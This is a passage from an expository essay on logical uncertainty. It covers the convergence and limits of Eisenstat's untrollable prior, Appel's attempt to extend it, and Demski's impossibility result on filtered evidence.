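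The probabilities also converge. Suppose a sentence A has μ(A) = 0.01, and a finite list of sentences that includes A has all but 0.0001 of the probability under μ. The process has about a 99% chance of drawing A before it draws anything outside the list. The list allows only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some day the theorems have ruled out every combination they ever will. From then on, new theorems can affect P(A) only through draws from outside the list, and those can change it by at most about 0.01. Using a longer list makes this bound as small as we like.

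The limit depends only on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If it sees every theorem of PA, the limit is a coherent distribution over completions of PA. This doesn't contradict the result that no program can compute such a distribution, because nobody can calculate how close the probabilities are to their limit on a given day.

Eisenstat's prior is computable, like the priors Demski's theorem covers, so it too gives total weight 0 to the worlds in which PA's theorems are all true. Giving those worlds total weight 0 therefore allows beliefs to swing forever but doesn't force them to.

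This reasoner doesn't really understand selection, though. It assumes that theorems come from a fixed distribution, which is false when a troll picks them. Even after a thousand theorems of the form "A implies B", it expects the next one to come from the same distribution as before, so it learns nothing about how the troll chooses. This keeps it safe, but in the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, one commenter called this way of avoiding trolls "a bit cheaty". The limits on P(A) hold even when the assumption is false, because they hold for any order of theorems.

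### Patterns it cannot learn

The protection is also weak for most sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a value of 0.01 or more. As another commenter pointed out, a troll may still be able to move the probabilities of all the others between 1% and 99%. Those probabilities settle eventually, but a claim about a remote digit of pi may have a tiny value of μ, so the limits barely constrain its probability before then.

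The prior can't learn from frequencies either. In the earlier example of 90 solved calculations, it would still assign probability 1/2 to the next one outputting 1, if the distribution treats claims and their negations alike. The known results become part of the sequence, but they don't change the distribution from which later sentences are drawn.

Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to add this kind of learning. His version keeps a pool of randomly chosen programs, each required to accept or reject a list of sentences within a time limit. One program might reject lists that contain a simple contradiction, while another might reject lists that contradict a particular source of theorems. When the programs disagree about whether S or "not S" should come next, the process picks one of the two at random, with probability proportional to the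 weight of the programs that support it, and removes the programs that supported the other. Conditioning on real theorems should favour the programs whose rules fit mathematics. The reasoner could learn to trust a reliable source and could be unsure of a complicated tautology, which Eisenstat's version doesn't allow.

Appel calls his arguments for these properties "handwaving" and identifies two gaps. First, a good rule may eventually reject both S and "not S". The process then removes the rule, so the reasoner expects sound rules to stop applying one day. Second, the method depends on S or "not S" appearing within a predictable time, which is hard to reconcile with the reasonable belief that nobody will prove either for a very long time.

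Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) also shows a limit to what any such repair can achieve. It considers how a listener should allow for a speaker's choice of what to say. Suppose that a listener has computable beliefs, gives S and "not S" a combined probability of at most 1, trusts the speaker to be truthful, and can learn any computable rule by which the speaker might choose sentences. If the speaker lists the theorems of PA, the listener eventually becomes more than 50% confident that the speaker is following this rule, and so gives every theorem a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. No computable beliefs can do that, so no listener can have all four properties. Eisenstat's reasoner lacks the ability to learn the speaker's rule.
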